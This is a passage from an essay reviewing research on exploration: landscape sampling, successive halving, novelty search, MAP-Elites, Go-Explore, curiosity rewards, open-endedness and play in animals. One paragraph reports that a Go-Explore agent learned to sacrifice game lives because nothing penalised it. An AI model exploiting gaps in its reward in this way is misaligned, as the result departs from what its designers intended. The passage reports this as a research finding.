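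Mersmann and colleagues tested the approach on 24 standard mathematical functions, which specialists had sorted into five groups. For problems with ten variables, some sets of features predicted the group perfectly, and most of the chosen features came from small samples. This test was easy because the classifier had trained on variants of the same functions. In a harder test with five variables, they left every variant of one function out of the training data at a time and predicted, on a four-level scale, how many optima that function had. Accuracy fell to about 73 per cent, even though the features came from samples of 5,000 points. The classifier could still distinguish functions with one optimum from those with more, with an error below 4 per cent.

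These results support the claim that samples reveal a landscape's general shape. They support less strongly the claim that an agent will then search better, because Mersmann and colleagues left the automatic choice of a search method to future work. Classifiers trained on one set of problems to choose a search method can also do badly on another set.

What an agent learns about a landscape can also depend on how it samples. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) presents a software toolbox with five sampling methods for this reason. Random walks are useful for measuring ruggedness, while walks that climb uphill are better for studying local optima and their basins. A broad sample of isolated points might miss both the ruggedness and the local optima with their basins.

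### Many starts and early results

If the basin of the best peak covers 10 per cent of the space, one random start has a 10 per cent chance of landing in it. With 30 independent starts, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the basin covers one millionth of the space, 30 starts give a chance of only 0.003 per cent, and the agent would need about three million starts for a 95 per cent chance.

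An agent can sample the best basin without knowing which of its starts are there. In the first case, about three of the 30 starts lie in the best basin, but the agent may see only 30 early values. If these are unrelated to the height of the peaks above them, and the agent can continue from only one start, its chance of picking a good one is still 10 per cent. It can climb from all 30, which takes 30 times as much work, or choose one by its early value, in the hope that early values predict final ones.

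Successive halving is a way to use early results without relying on them too heavily. The agent gives every option a short trial, drops the worse half, doubles the number of trials for each survivor and repeats. With 64 options and 384 trials, it spends 64 trials in each of six rounds:

| Round | Options | Trials for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
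| 6 | 2 | 32 |

The two finalists receive 63 trials each. If the agent instead divided the 384 trials equally among the 64 options, each would get six. Suppose that one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the others succeed half the time. With six trials each, an average of about one weaker option will succeed every time by luck, and the agent picks the best option only about 19 per cent of the time. Successive halving, with the results added up across rounds, finds it roughly half the time. The first round is the riskiest because a single failure usually eliminates an option, and the best option has about a 23 per cent chance of being eliminated then.

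Halving does worse if early results are systematically misleading. In *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*, Campos, Adami and Wilke simulated populations evolving at different mutation rates. Populations with high rates improved faster during the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps because they tried more combinations, but they ended with lower average fitness because harmful mutations kept arriving after they had found a good peak. An agent that compared the rates after 1,000 steps could easily keep the wrong ones.

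Campos and colleagues propose using a few short runs to find the mutation rate at which a population can no longer hold on to the peak it has found and starts to drift, then starting the long runs slightly below that rate. In their simulations with 32 genes and K = 8, the best individuals appeared at a mutation rate of 0.005 per gene, while average fitness was highest at 0.001. This proposal is close to the thesis because the short runs measure a property of the landscape that guides the later search, without having to pick an early winner or predict the search's outcome.

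### How broad the search should be

An agent with a fixed number of trials can spread them over many options or concentrate them on a few. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, worked out the best division for an agent that must assign all its trials before it sees any results. Each trial succeeds or fails, and in the basic model every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After the trials, the agent chooses the option with the highest estimated rate. If it tries M options L times each, the expected success rate of its choice is

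U = 1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] / [(L + 1)^M (L + 2)].

With four trials, trying more options is better. Trying four options once each gives an expected success rate of 0.646, while trying two options twice each gives 0.611. With 100 trials, trying 100 options once each gives only 0.667, because about half the options succeed on their one trial and the agent cannot tell which of these is best. Trying two options 50 times each gives a similar rate, 0.663, because the agent knows both rates accurately but has only two options to choose from. Trying ten options ten times each gives 0.869.

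For large budgets, the best number of options to try is close to the square root of the number of trials. An agent with 10,000 trials should try about 100 options. In the basic model, trying a new option on every trial is best only up to about five trials. That limit is three when good options are common and about ten when they are rare, and it rises steeply as they become rarer.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also let the agent see results between waves of trials. The agent must fix the size of every wave in advance, but it gives each new wave to the options with the most successes so far. The best schedules start with many options and narrow them down, much like successive halving. They cover more options than the best one-off division of trials because the agent can quickly abandon poor ones. An agent using the simple square-root rule still got within 9 per cent of the best schedule's reward.

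People seem to search in a similar way. Vidal and colleagues (2022), in *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, asked volunteers to divide a limited number of samples among several dozen apricot suppliers and then choose the best. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* (2025) reports that people come close to the best policy in such experiments, adjusting how many options they try to the number of samples they have and to how common good options are.

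Depth has a larger advantage when each choice leads to further choices. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, studied an agent that plans by exploring a tree of possible actions. In most of the cases they examined, the agent did best by considering just two branches at each step and looking as far ahead as it could. Considering more branches helped mainly when the agent could sample fewer than ten points or when rewards were rare.

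These results are evidence against always sampling more broadly, but they do not refute the thesis about landscapes. In the model behind the apricot experiment, the options are unrelated, so the agent has to test each one separately. On a smooth landscape, it can combine the results of neighbouring trials, so testing ten neighbouring designs once each may provide nearly as much information about their region as testing one design ten times. This advantage disappears as the landscape becomes more rugged. How broadly an agent should sample therefore depends partly on how strongly the results of neighbouring designs are correlated, which it may have to learn by sampling.

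### Where a wide sample misleads

A sample of a fitness landscape can be misleading. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) lists two well-known difficulties for search. One is the needle in a haystack, a solution with nothing around it to show that it is near. The other is the deceptive path, which looks promising but doesn't lead to a good solution. If a landscape is flat except for one narrow peak, almost every sample will miss the peak, and the landscape will look flat.

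Deceptive landscapes are worse, because a wide sample makes the agent confident in the wrong direction. Suppose a design has 20 binary genes and its fitness equals the number of zeros, except that the design with no zeros has a fitness of 21. The fitnesses of neighbouring designs have a correlation of about 0.9, and a linear formula fits almost every sample exactly. An agent that relies on the sample will climb to a fitness of 20 and stop. Only the best design and its 20 neighbours lead to the higher peak, so a random start has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching it. The agent misses only one point of fitness in this example, but the missed peak could be any height and a typical sample would look the same.

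A basin's share of the space shrinks quickly as variables are added. A basin that spans half the range of every variable covers a quarter of the space with two variables, about a thousandth with ten and about a millionth with 20. Mersmann and colleagues' sample grows only in proportion to the number of variables, so it becomes sparser as the problem gets larger. *Sampling on Random Subspaces under Limited Data* (2026) explains that with small samples or many variables, landscape features can vary widely from one sample to the next. It also describes an easier way to get data, which is to use the points that a search method visits anyway. As with the shopping assistant, though, such data come mostly from places that the learner already prefers.

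A survey also goes out of date if the landscape moves, so an agent has to repeat it before the old one becomes misleading. In Mintz and Fu's moving-peak model, any increase in exploration lowered average fitness when the two ends of the trait range were joined into a circle. Their agents explored at random, however, so this does not show that a survey would be useless. Slow change can even help an agent find higher fitness. Campos and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple climber on a slowly changing landscape moved from peak to peak, and its average fitness was higher than that of a typical local optimum.

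Sampling can change the landscape. Bahçeci and colleagues modelled companies searching for innovations, where each visit multiplies the fitness of a point and its surroundings by a fixed factor. A factor above 1 represents growing demand, and a factor below 1 represents a market that is filling up. If the factor is 0.9, ten visits reduce a point's fitness to 35 per cent of its original value, so early measurements become outdated. Some of the most successful strategies in these simulations followed regions where fitness was rising.

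Harmful samples are the most serious problem for the part of the thesis that concerns danger. The steps in Weinberger's random walk don't depend on fitness, so the walk enters bad regions as readily as good ones. If 1 per cent of designs are fatal, a lone agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 independent trials. Survival is also weak evidence of safety, because even if 3 per cent of designs were fatal, about one agent in 20 would survive 100 trials. A landscape that is smooth on average can still have sudden drops. Weinberger's example is sickle cell anaemia, in which a change at one point in a gene can be lethal.

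An agent can learn about fatal regions by sampling them only if something protects it from the harm. A population can survive losing some of its members, parents can protect a child while it explores broadly early in life, and a robot can try out movements in simulation before it has to recover from real damage. A lone agent without such protection needs a warning it can recognise before each trial.

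## Simulation experiments with open-ended search

An agent on a deceptive fitness landscape may do better if it stops using fitness to guide its search. Researchers have used simulations to test whether open-ended search, which has no fixed final goal, can reach goals that a direct search misses. Simulations suit this work because a failed trial uses only computing time.

### Novelty search in deceptive mazes

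A goal-directed search that tests only small variations on its best candidate can stop at a local optimum. Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) describe an exception in *Agent Spaces*. In a finite environment where the agent observes everything that matters, any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing what the agent does in a single situation. But to find that change, the learner has to estimate the value of every action in every situation, which is impractical in a large problem.

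Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced fitness with a score for being different. Their algorithm, novelty search, evolves a population of controllers for a robot or other agent:

1. The designer chooses how to describe a behaviour, such as by the robot's final position, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.
2. The algorithm runs each new controller and records its behaviour, x.
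3. It finds the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The novelty of x is its average distance from them, ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.
4. If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, x enters the archive.
5. The controllers with the highest novelty reproduce, with random changes.
6. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 until some controller happens to reach the goal.

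The goal tells the algorithm when to stop, but has no influence on which controllers reproduce.

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot had to reach a goal in each of two mazes within a fixed time. The neural networks that steered it were produced by NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing which networks reproduced: by the novelty of the robot's final position, by how close it ended to the goal, and at random. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, the search also had to go through networks that left the robot much farther from the goal before it could find one that reached it.

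| Basis for selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast, averaging 18,274 trials compared with 56,334 when selecting for closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. A robot that stops in a dead end near the goal scores well on closeness, so its descendants end up in the same dead end. Under novelty search, ending there scores lower as more robots do it, so the population spreads into the rest of the maze.

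This advantage disappeared when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, which had limited the number of possible new behaviours. Robots could then earn novelty scores indefinitely by stopping at new points in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in five of 100 runs and the goal-directed search in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

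The designer's description of behaviour also helps the search. A robot's final position decides whether it has solved a maze, so a search for new final positions is likely to reach the goal eventually. But the description did not have to be exact. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently when the description recorded 200 points along the robot's path, and it did about as well as before when the final position was recorded only as a square on a grid, except on the coarsest grids.

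*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later used harder mazes to compare novelty search with surprise search, which rewards behaviours that differ from those predicted from recent trends. In the most deceptive maze, surprise search succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and goal-directed search in none. Lehman and Stanley also reported that novelty search beat goal-directed search at making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

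In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) hypothesize that for most ambitious goals, as in the hard maze, steady improvement towards the goal does not lead to it. The maze results only weakly support this broad claim, because the mazes were built to be deceptive. But the results do show that a goal-directed search can fail almost completely on a problem that the same algorithm solves easily when it ignores the goal.

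### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

Novelty search keeps a behaviour because it is new, however badly it performs. An algorithm called MAP-Elites instead looks for the best performer of every kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out its steps:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight.
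2. The user divides the range of each feature into intervals, which makes a grid of cells.
3. The algorithm generates some random designs, tests them and keeps the best one in each cell.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a copy of its design with random changes.
5. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's features.
6. If that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, the copy takes the place.
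7. The algorithm repeats steps 4 to 6 until it has used up its budget.

The search keeps a mediocre tall robot until it finds a better one of the same height and weight, and the mediocre robot's descendants may become excellent short ones. Mouret and Clune therefore expected the search to get past regions of poor designs that stop ordinary methods. They reported that it often found a better design overall than methods that look only for the best one, although they described their data as preliminary.

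Of the methods in this section, MAP-Elites comes closest to surveying a fitness landscape before choosing where to settle. But it discards the failures in each cell, so its map shows how good each kind of design can be, not how often such designs fail. It also needs many trials. To reduce the number, Mouret (2018) proposed in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best designs of different kinds have much in common, so they probably lie close together in the space of possible designs. If so, a search can concentrate on that region once it has found a few of these designs.

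In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested whether such a map helps a robot cope with damage. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers specified how it walked. Before any damage, they ran MAP-Elites in a simulator, describing each gait by the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five possible values for each leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits and their simulated speeds.

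Cully and colleagues then damaged the real robot, without telling it what was broken. The robot predicted the speed of each gait x as

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p).

P(x) is the gait's speed in the simulator. The list m contains the speeds the robot has measured since the damage, and p contains the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The factor kᵀK⁻¹ gives more weight to tested gaits that resemble x. If a gait that relies on the front left leg is much slower than predicted, the robot lowers its predictions for similar gaits. The robot chooses each test by an upper confidence bound, much as a bandit learner does, and stops when a measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction.

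The baseline was a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, from 40 trials of the method in each condition.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
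| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to find its new gait. The same kind of search over all 36 numbers, without the map, found no gait that worked. A robotic arm tested with 14 different combinations of faulty joints usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

This is strong evidence that exploring widely in advance can prepare an agent for a change it has not met, and the final test was on a physical robot. The search was thorough as well as broad, with 40 million trials, or about 3,000 for every gait in the map. The exploration also depended on a simulator that resembled the robot closely enough for the predictions to be useful.

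### Go-Explore

In some video games, rewards are so far apart that an agent almost never reaches one by chance. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, requires precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. *Go-Explore* (2019) presents an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new situations to the archive. In the original version, the algorithm could return by reloading a saved state of the game. A second stage then trained a policy to reproduce the best runs under less predictable conditions.

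The 20-step combination lock shows why returning helps so much. An agent pressing at random needed about 2.1 million presses on average to open it. If the agent can reload the furthest step it has reached, it needs an average of two presses per step, or about 40 in total.

Earlier algorithms that rewarded curiosity averaged about 11,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 without special knowledge of the game and 666,474 when its designers gave it some easily available information, and its best run scored over 18 million. In *Pitfall*, another game with very sparse rewards, it averaged 59,494 with similar information. *First return, then explore* (2020) later reported that Go-Explore had substantially beaten the human record of 1.2 million on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

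Agents in the real world can't reload an earlier situation, so these scores are not direct evidence about them. *First return, then explore* also describes a version that doesn't need saved states because it learns a policy for returning to a chosen situation. However, the game still restarts after a failed attempt.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Another way to make an agent explore is to give it an intrinsic reward, which it generates for itself when it meets something new or learns something. The simplest kind rewards prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation, and its reward for a step is

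r = ‖ŝ − s‖²,

where ŝ is the predicted observation and s the actual one. A corridor that the agent has never entered produces large errors at first, so the agent goes there. As the model improves, the errors shrink and the agent moves on.

This reward fails when part of the environment is unpredictable. Suppose a television shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent receives a reward of 0.25 every time it looks. Once the agent has learned its way around the rest of the building, no other place gives as much reward, so it stays in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

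Information gain avoids this problem by rewarding changes in the model. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, studied agents that move between a limited number of situations, or states, and estimate the probability of each result of an action. The predicted information gain of action a in state s is

PIG(a, s) = Σ p(s*) × D(p⁺ ‖ p), summed over every possible next state s*.

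Here p is the agent's current estimate of the probabilities, and p⁺ is the estimate it would have after observing s*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the Lai–Robbins bound. Little and Sommer proved that, if the agent's initial assumptions are sound, this quantity equals the expected reduction in what the agent still has to learn. The agent can calculate this quantity before acting.

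If the agent starts by treating all probabilities as equally likely, its first look at the random television is worth about 0.08 bits. After 50 zeros and 50 ones, another look is worth only about 0.00007 bits, even though the next digit is still just as hard to predict. By then the agent has learned that the television is random, so it has almost no reason to keep watching.

In large environments, exact information gain is hard to calculate, so designers often train several models and reward the agent for going where they disagree. In symbols,

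r = tr(Cov(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_M)),

which is the total variance of the M predictions. With enough data, all the models should predict the same average for pure noise, and the reward should disappear. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, point out that real models have limited capacity, and that agents seeking novelty in this way tend to prefer chaotic events. A robot arm throws, flips and pokes objects, because a tiny difference in its movement changes where they land. It spends little time lining them up or stacking them.

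Sancaktar and colleagues added a second reward for order. Their method lists the relations between objects, such as the horizontal distance between each pair of blocks, and calculates

r = Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of the list taken up by relation x. The value is highest, at zero, when every relation is the same. A simulated arm with six blocks and no assigned task then built towers and other regular structures. It later did much better at assembly tasks that it had never practised than an arm rewarded for novelty alone. Varied activity with no assigned task is close to the definition of play for software, so the experiment suggests that how an agent plays affects what it can do afterwards. It compared two kinds of play, however, and does not show that an agent needs play at all.

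### Exploring first and getting tasks later

Little and Sommer tested more directly whether information gathered for its own sake is useful later. They generated 200 small worlds of each of three types:

- **Dense Worlds** had ten states and four actions, and any action could lead to any state with some probability.
- **Mazes** had 36 rooms and four unreliable moves, with 30 hidden transporters that sent the agent back to a base room.
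- **1-2-3 Worlds** had 20 states and three actions. The first action always led to the same state, the second to one of two and the third to one of three.

The agents explored without any external reward. One chose actions at random, while others used rules from earlier research, such as going to the least visited states. Two used predicted information gain, one considering only the next step and the other planning ten steps ahead. Little and Sommer also included an ideal learner that could jump to any state at any time, which set an upper limit on how fast an agent could learn.

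In Dense Worlds, an agent acting at random learned about as much as the ideal learner could, so planning did not help. In Mazes, the most informative rooms were often several moves away, so an agent that looked one step ahead did no better than a random one, and planning made a large difference. In 1-2-3 Worlds, both the reward for information and the planning helped. Going to the least visited states was worse than acting at random in two of the three types of world.

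Little and Sommer then stopped the agents at several points and gave them two tasks. In the navigation task, an agent used its model of the world to find the shortest route between any two states. In the other, rewards appeared at random places, and the agent had to collect as many as it could in 100 steps. The agent that planned for information was among the best on both tasks in every type of world. The only other agents to achieve this were the controls that had special advantages.

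The result supports the idea that exploration prepares an agent for tasks it has not yet faced. All the agents explored in some way, so the experiment measures only the benefit of exploring well. That benefit was close to zero in Dense Worlds. The agents also began with accurate information about how the worlds had been generated. An animal or robot in unfamiliar surroundings may know much less, and Little and Sommer left the effect of false assumptions to future research.

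They also suggested that seeking information gain corresponds to investigation in animals and children, while seeking varied but predictable sensations corresponds to play. On this view, an agent investigates until its model is good, then plays by using the model in many different ways. The experiments did not test this idea.

### Is open-endedness essential for superhuman AI?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the boldest claim for open-ended search. Their definition depends on an observer who watches a system produce a series of artefacts, which can be designs, theorems, game strategies or anything else. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact T after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both

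- **novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later artefact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], and
- **learnable:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In an open-ended system, an observer who stops studying will eventually meet something harder to predict, but more study always makes any given future artefact easier to predict. A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because nothing is new once the observer has learned the odds. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

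Hughes and colleagues argue that people and societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. They do not expect models trained on a fixed set of human data to acquire this ability, because such data rarely record how discoveries were made. In their view, a system has to make and test its own hypotheses, as a scientist does.

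Hughes and colleagues take their examples from AI research before 2025. AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, but it could only play Go. An agent called AdA trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month. POET evolved simulated terrains together with the agents that crossed them, and moved agents from one terrain to another. Some of these agents eventually crossed terrains that agents could not learn to cross through direct training, but Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

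The POET and hard maze experiments support part of the argument, because in both, the search reached goals through behaviours that a direct search would have rejected. But every system in these experiments had limits, and even the six-legged robot's map had only 15,625 cells to fill. None of the experiments compared a broadly capable AI system that uses open-ended search with one that does not, so they don't directly test whether such search is "essential".

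Hughes and colleagues' definition raises another difficulty for the claim. A system could surpass every person at every existing task and then stop improving. It would still be superhuman, but an observer with enough time would find nothing new in it. A system could also become so advanced that people could no longer learn from its output, and it would then no longer be open-ended for human observers under the definition. The claim is therefore most plausible for a system that keeps making discoveries people can understand, which is a narrower category than superhuman intelligence in general.

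Novelty search struggles in unlimited spaces because most new behaviours there are pointless. Hughes and colleagues expect language models to help with this problem. A model trained on human writing can partly predict what people find interesting, so it can suggest promising changes and evaluate the results. By 2024, researchers had used this approach in Eureka, which evolves reward functions for teaching robots physical skills, and in FunSearch, which evolves programs and found new results in mathematics. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extended it to longer programs and to practical problems such as scheduling work in data centres. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both use an automatic test to score each program, so the search can try new methods, but the measure of success stays fixed.

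### What free resets leave out

In most of these experiments, a failed trial has no effect on the next. If a wrong press destroyed the combination lock, an agent with saved states would still open it in about 40 presses, because it could reload after every mistake. An agent without saved states would almost certainly fail. For the agent with saved states, the usual measure in this research, the average number of trials to success, would be the same whether or not mistakes were fatal.

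Free resets can also teach an agent to be careless. According to *First return, then explore*, the version of Go-Explore that used its own policy to return to earlier states learned to sacrifice lives in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the game did not penalise it for doing so. It died to get past hazards or to reach the entrance of a room sooner, and often arrived at the treasure room with no lives left. A programming error then stopped it from progressing, so the researchers ended each of its games at the first death. Novelty search goes further and rewards new kinds of failure. Lehman and Stanley explain that it rewards a walking robot for falling over in a way that no earlier robot has. This is useful in a simulator, because a new way of falling may be a step towards walking, but it would be an expensive way to train a real robot.

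A real agent also could not survive anywhere near this many trials. If one in a hundred of the simulated gaits would have wrecked the six-legged robot, building a single map on physical hardware would have wrecked about 400,000 robots.

Some experiments exclude permanent mistakes by design. If an agent could become permanently cut off from some states in a 1-2-3 World, Little and Sommer discarded that world and generated another. Their agents could therefore never enter a trap, and a reward for information gave them no reason to avoid one. Little and Sommer acknowledge that visiting fewer states may be wise when an agent can survive in only a few, and they leave the balance between caution and exploration to later work.

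Cully and colleagues' robot did nearly all its exploring safely in a simulator. But it chose which few gaits to try physically by their predicted speed and uncertainty, without accounting for the risk of further damage, such as another broken leg.

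## Field and laboratory studies of animals

Exploration and play can kill a wild animal, so they help animals survive only if the benefit outweighs the deaths they cause. Biologists test this by recording how individual animals behave, how long they live and how many young they raise.

### Exploration and boldness

Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, treat boldness and exploration as separate traits. Boldness is how an animal responds to danger, and exploration is how it responds to unfamiliar objects and places. An animal can explore a new meadow thoroughly and still run as soon as it sees a hawk. A bold animal can also take many risks without learning from them, so a benefit from boldness would not show that animals need to explore.

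*Fitness consequences of personality* (Smith and Blumstein, 2008) combined published results for many species. Bolder animals, especially males, reproduced more successfully but died sooner. More exploratory animals survived better, with no clear difference in reproduction. This supports the claim about exploration, but few studies existed at the time, and they only compared animals that explored more with animals that explored less.

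A later meta-analysis, *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival* (2020) by Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä, tested the prediction that animals with riskier habits die sooner and found no such pattern overall. Differences in behaviour accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in survival, and risk-takers lived longer in the wild but not in laboratories. Moiron and colleagues suggest that these animals may have been stronger to begin with and so could survive the risks. They counted exploration as one of several risky behaviours, so their main result does not separate its effect from that of boldness.

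Warrington, van der Marel and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, tried to measure boldness and exploration separately in Cape ground squirrels, which live in groups in the dry parts of southern Africa. They trapped 434 females a total of 2,150 times between 2011 and 2021. They measured boldness by how readily a female entered a baited trap, and exploration by how many different groups of burrows she visited. Bold females were more likely to survive each year and bred no more successfully than the rest, although the researchers had expected them to breed more and die sooner. A female's exploration score was not consistent over time, so it did not reflect a lasting trait.

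Even the result for boldness is uncertain, because Warrington and colleagues also relied on the traps to tell which females were alive. They presumed a female dead if they never caught her again, even if she had only learned to avoid traps. Of 316 females, 94 per cent were caught every year until they stopped being caught at all, which suggests that short absences were rare. But this check could not detect a female that avoided traps permanently. A trap is also an unfamiliar object, so by Ryan and colleagues' definition an animal that enters one is partly exploring.

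Birds released outside their native range offer a more direct test of how animals cope with unfamiliar environments. Daniel Sol and colleagues compared more than 600 such releases in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005). Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were more inclined to innovate, such as by trying new foods. In *Unraveling the life history of successful invaders* (2012), Sol and colleagues analysed more than 2,700 releases and found that successful species generally prioritized future breeding over present breeding. A bird with many breeding seasons ahead loses less if its first attempts fail, and it has more time to explore.

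These comparisons are between species, however, and nobody measured how much each released bird explored. People also chose which species to release, where, and in what numbers, and these choices can affect whether a population survives.

### Play and survival in wild mammals

*Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos* (Fagen and Fagen, 2009) describes a study of young bears at Pack Creek, Alaska, from 1985 to 1994. Bears that played more were more likely to survive to independence. A well-fed cub might both play more and live longer, so Fagen and Fagen used regression to control for the cubs' condition, litter size, salmon supply and differences between mothers. None of these fully explained the link between play and survival.

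The Fagens' ten-year study of brown bear cubs at one creek is some of the best field evidence that play helps animals survive, but it covered only a limited number of litters, and cubs in the same litter share a mother and a food supply. Ryan and colleagues interpret the Fagens' earlier work as evidence that play reduces deaths from stress. The association between play and survival could also arise because severely stressed animals tend to stop playing.

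Feral foals that played more also survived better, and they were in better condition as yearlings even though they stopped suckling earlier. Their mothers lost more condition, which suggests they were investing more in their foals. When researchers compared a son and a daughter of the same mare, the son played more if the mare was in good condition, and the daughter played more if the mare was in poor condition. A foal's play therefore partly reflects its mother's investment, which may also improve the foal's survival and condition in other ways.

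*Communication is key*, another study of feral horses, found that foals were more likely to reach the age of one if their mothers communicated with them often during the first ten weeks. This held after the researchers controlled for suckling, the distance between mare and foal, and the mare's condition. An attentive mother could explain why a foal both plays a lot and survives.

Belding's ground squirrels, which live in mountain meadows in the western United States, are easier to study because they do most of their playing in their first two weeks above ground. Ryan and colleagues report a 2014 study by Nunes in which females that played more when young were more likely to wean a litter as yearlings. Weaning a litter is a direct measure of reproduction, but the study was correlational. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels* (2004) found that heavier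 juveniles played more, so body condition may again partly explain the result.

To get around this problem, Ryan and colleagues randomly assigned 21 squirrel litters to three groups of seven. In one group, an observer walked towards any squirrels that were playing until they stopped. In another, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. The researchers left the third group alone.

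At the beginning and end of the play period, a person walked towards each squirrel from about 20 metres away and recorded the distance at which it fled. The final sample was 115 squirrels. All three groups became more cautious with age, but caution increased less in the squirrels whose play the observer had interrupted. The other two groups did not differ.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the squirrels' initial condition explains the result. Habituation is a more plausible alternative, because the test of caution was a person walking towards the squirrels, and the play-disrupted group had repeatedly seen a person walk straight towards them without harming them. The second group had also met people, but less often and less directly. A test with a model predator would help to separate habituation from an effect of disrupted play.

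The experiment did not test whether extra caution improves survival. Eight of the original 126 juveniles disappeared in their first two weeks above ground, three of them from the play-disrupted group, and these are far too few to compare survival between groups.

Other studies have found no benefit from play. In papers published in 2003 and 2005, Lynda Sharpe, working partly with Michael Cherry, tested several popular explanations for play in wild meerkats. Meerkats that played more when young did not win more fights later. Play did not make them less aggressive or more attached to the group, and they did not prefer to leave home with their usual playmates. Knowable Magazine describes similar results in captive animals. Otters that often juggled rocks were no better than others at getting food out of puzzles, and kittens that grew up with plenty of toys did not become especially good hunters.

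Sharpe's results are evidence against several specific benefits of play in meerkats, but she did not test whether playful meerkats coped better with unfamiliar situations. Pellis and Pellis add that play fighting may teach an animal to fight, but only if the movements resemble those of a real fight. They also argue that because species and kinds of play differ, any test of a single function is likely to fail. They may be right, but their view makes it easy to explain away a negative result. For a test to be useful, researchers would have to specify in advance which species and which skill should show the benefit.

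### Rats that grow up without play

Experiments on rats provide stronger evidence about cause, because researchers can decide which animals play. A typical play-deprivation experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers take young rats from their mothers at about three weeks of age.
2. They keep some of them apart from other juveniles for the next three weeks, when rats normally play most.
3. They return these rats to company until adulthood.
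4. They compare them with rats that had playmates throughout.

Knowable Magazine reports that the deprived rats grow up with a less-developed prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in decisions and social behaviour. They tend to have worse short-term memory and impulse control, and often miss threatening gestures from other rats. Pellis told the magazine that they are also worse at fighting, mating and coping with a new environment.

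Raising a young rat alone deprives it of play, but also of touch, warmth, grooming and company, any of which might affect its brain. Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by separating two young rats with a clear divider that had small holes, so they could see, hear and smell each other but not play. As adults, these rats had weaker inhibitory signals in the prefrontal cortex than rats that had played freely.

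In one task, the rats chose between two options that differed in how often they gave a reward, and after a run of correct choices the better option became the worse one. The rats deprived of play completed more of these reversals than the others but used a simpler strategy, so their behaviour was hard to describe as a deficit. An hour of play a day partly restored normal behaviour but did not prevent the change in the brain.

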